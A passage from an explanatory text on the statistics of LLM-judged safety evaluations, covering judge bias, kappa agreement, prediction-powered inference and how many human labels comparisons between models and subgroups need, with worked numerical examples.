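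The bootstrap can't detect the error because it reuses the judge's labels. Corrections for multiple comparisons don't remove it either, because they address differences due to chance, and this difference comes from the judge's error. Testing on fresh prompts can correct an exaggerated largest difference, but if the same judge labels them, the second test would reproduce the false difference and seem to confirm it.

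Judge errors do less damage to a comparison between two models within a category. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless medical answers from both A and B, the gap between them shrinks somewhat but keeps its sign. A judge that errs more on one model in one category can produce a false difference. In the running example, the judge flagged 10 responses from B and 5 from A on medical misinformation. If five of B's flagged responses were actually harmless, those errors would account for the whole reversal. Someone with medical training could check the 15 flagged responses and a sample of the unflagged ones in an afternoon, and should do so before anyone writes more prompts or tries to explain the result.

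### Agreement with human raters

Researchers commonly defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people on a small sample, often with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. By convention, values above 0.61 count as "substantial" and values above 0.81 as "almost perfect". The researchers then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's labels.

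Arawjo simulated this practice using judges with various built-in biases, in comparisons where the true difference was zero. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, the risk fell as kappa rose, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

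Better agreement can bring more false positives, probably because agreement mostly measures how well the judge sorts good responses from bad ones across the whole sample, and a small bias towards one group barely lowers it. Less random error in the judge's scores also makes a small bias more likely to be statistically significant. The exact rates depend on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate, so they show what can happen at a given level of agreement but not how often it happens with real judges.

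Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models then scored the essays, and their average agreed with a sample of the human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and the differences between three of the six pairs of topics remained significant after Holm's correction. Compared with the human raters, the models scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low on a five-point scale.

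Arawjo concludes that nobody should ever rely on tests of uncorrected judge scores. This rule is stricter than necessary for very large differences, but sensible for most comparisons between current models, where the differences are smaller. If one model's ASR is 60% and another's is 5%, the judge could have produced the whole gap only if its error rates differed enormously between the two models.

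### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a judge's labels on every response with human labels on a random sample. It uses the sample to estimate the judge's error and corrects the result for the full set, even if the cause of the error is unknown.

In the second category above, the judge flagged 140 of 1,000 responses. Suppose the testers do not know that the true rate is 5%.

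1. They draw 100 of the 1,000 responses at random.
2. People label the 100 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and find 6 harmful.
3. The testers count the judge's flags on the same 100 responses. There are 16, including 5 of the 6 that people called harmful.
4. They start from the human rate of 6% and adjust it for the luck of the draw. The judge flagged 16% of the sample but only 14% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many harmful responses.

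Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the estimate as

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the judge's labels count. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of labels move together, and for yes-or-no labels it is

λ = (share that both flag − human rate × judge's rate) / (judge's rate × (1 − judge's rate))

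with all the rates taken from the sample. Here it is (0.05 − 0.06 × 0.16) / (0.16 × 0.84) = 0.30, and the corrected rate is 6% + 0.30 × (14% − 16%) = 5.4%.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels on all 1,000 responses | 14.0% | 11.8% to 16.2% |
| Human labels on 100 responses | 6.0% | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| Corrected, with λ = 1 | 4.0% | −2.3% to 10.3% |
| Corrected, with λ = 0.30 | 5.4% | 1.2% to 9.6% |

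The judge's interval is the narrowest and the only one that misses the true rate. Setting λ to 1 amounts to subtracting the judge's average error, and with a judge this poor it gives a wider interval than the human labels alone. (All four intervals come from the usual bell-curve formulas, which are rough with only six harmful responses in the sample.)

The corrected interval is much wider than the judge's because it includes the uncertainty from having only 100 human labels. An analyst who subtracted the judge's error but kept its narrow interval would claim far too much precision, as Arawjo warns. A bootstrap can produce the corrected interval if it resamples the labelled and unlabelled responses separately and recomputes the correction each time.

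To estimate the difference between two models, people label both models' responses to each sampled prompt. The testers then apply the same formula to the paired scores of +1, 0 and −1, with λ calculated from the covariance between the human and judge scores. The sample must be random. If testers label only the responses that look doubtful, the judge's error on those is a poor guide to its error on the rest. They must also not adjust the judge's instructions after seeing the labelled sample, because the judge would then do better on the sample than elsewhere and the correction would be too small.

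In the essay example, the corrected test used 30 human-scored essays per topic and gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples, and the test found a difference between topics in 5% of them.

### Why each subgroup needs its own labels

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the judge's errors once and apply them everywhere. Lee and colleagues use a correction that makes this possible by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

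true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

They show that the labelled responses may contain a different share of harmful ones from the test, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. In a comparison of subgroups, that condition is exactly what is in doubt. Suppose that testers pool their labels from the two categories with FPRs of 2% and 10%, and obtain an average FPR of 6%:

first category: (6.4 − 6) / (90 − 6) = 0.5%

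second category: (14 − 6) / (90 − 6) = 9.5%

The correction increases the false difference between the categories from 7.6 to 9.0 points. When the formula uses each category's own false positive rate, it gives 5% for both.

Fiedler found the same problem between models on real data. On biology questions from a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Based on Mistral Large's judgments, Gemma was instead 12.7 points behind, with an interval of 7.9 to 17.3. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. This estimate was too high, and its interval narrowly missed the true difference of 4.8 points.

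No method did well on Gemma's answers because the judge was so poor at grading them. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends publishing this figure for each model with an interval, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. Checking whether the judge is equally good on every model requires labels from every model, so sharing labels saves much less labeling than expected.

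Testers who want one figure for the whole test can still choose items for human labelling by subgroup. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, draw the human-labelled sample separately from each part of the data. They expect this to improve the overall estimate when the automatic judge is more accurate on some parts than others.

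### How many labels

Arawjo's software refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and he advises aiming for at least 30. He bases the floor of 15 loosely on his simulations and on earlier findings that prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few labels. The value of the judge's additional labels depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge labels:

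effective number of human labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all responses))

In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.22, so the 100 human labels are worth about 124 labels. For the category with an FPR of 2%, ρ² would be about 0.61, and the same 100 labels would be worth about 220. Arawjo suggests a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

By that formula, a judge adds little to a test as small as the running example. With 15 of the 50 prompts in a category labelled by hand and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective number of labels rises only from 15 to about 21. Labelling Arawjo's preferred 30 prompts in all eight categories for both models would take 480 of the 800 responses, so the testers would do better to have people label everything. The correction becomes worthwhile with thousands of responses per subgroup.

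The floor of 15 is also too low for most safety tests. If 5% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 15 contains no harmful response 46% of the time, in which case it can't be used to estimate how many the judge misses. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defence, which is enough to detect a judge that fails badly but would often miss a subtler problem. If the judge's FPR were 11.7% on A and 5.0% on B, as in the scenario where judge error accounted for their whole difference, a check of 100 responses from each model would find a significant difference in FPR only about 37% of the time.
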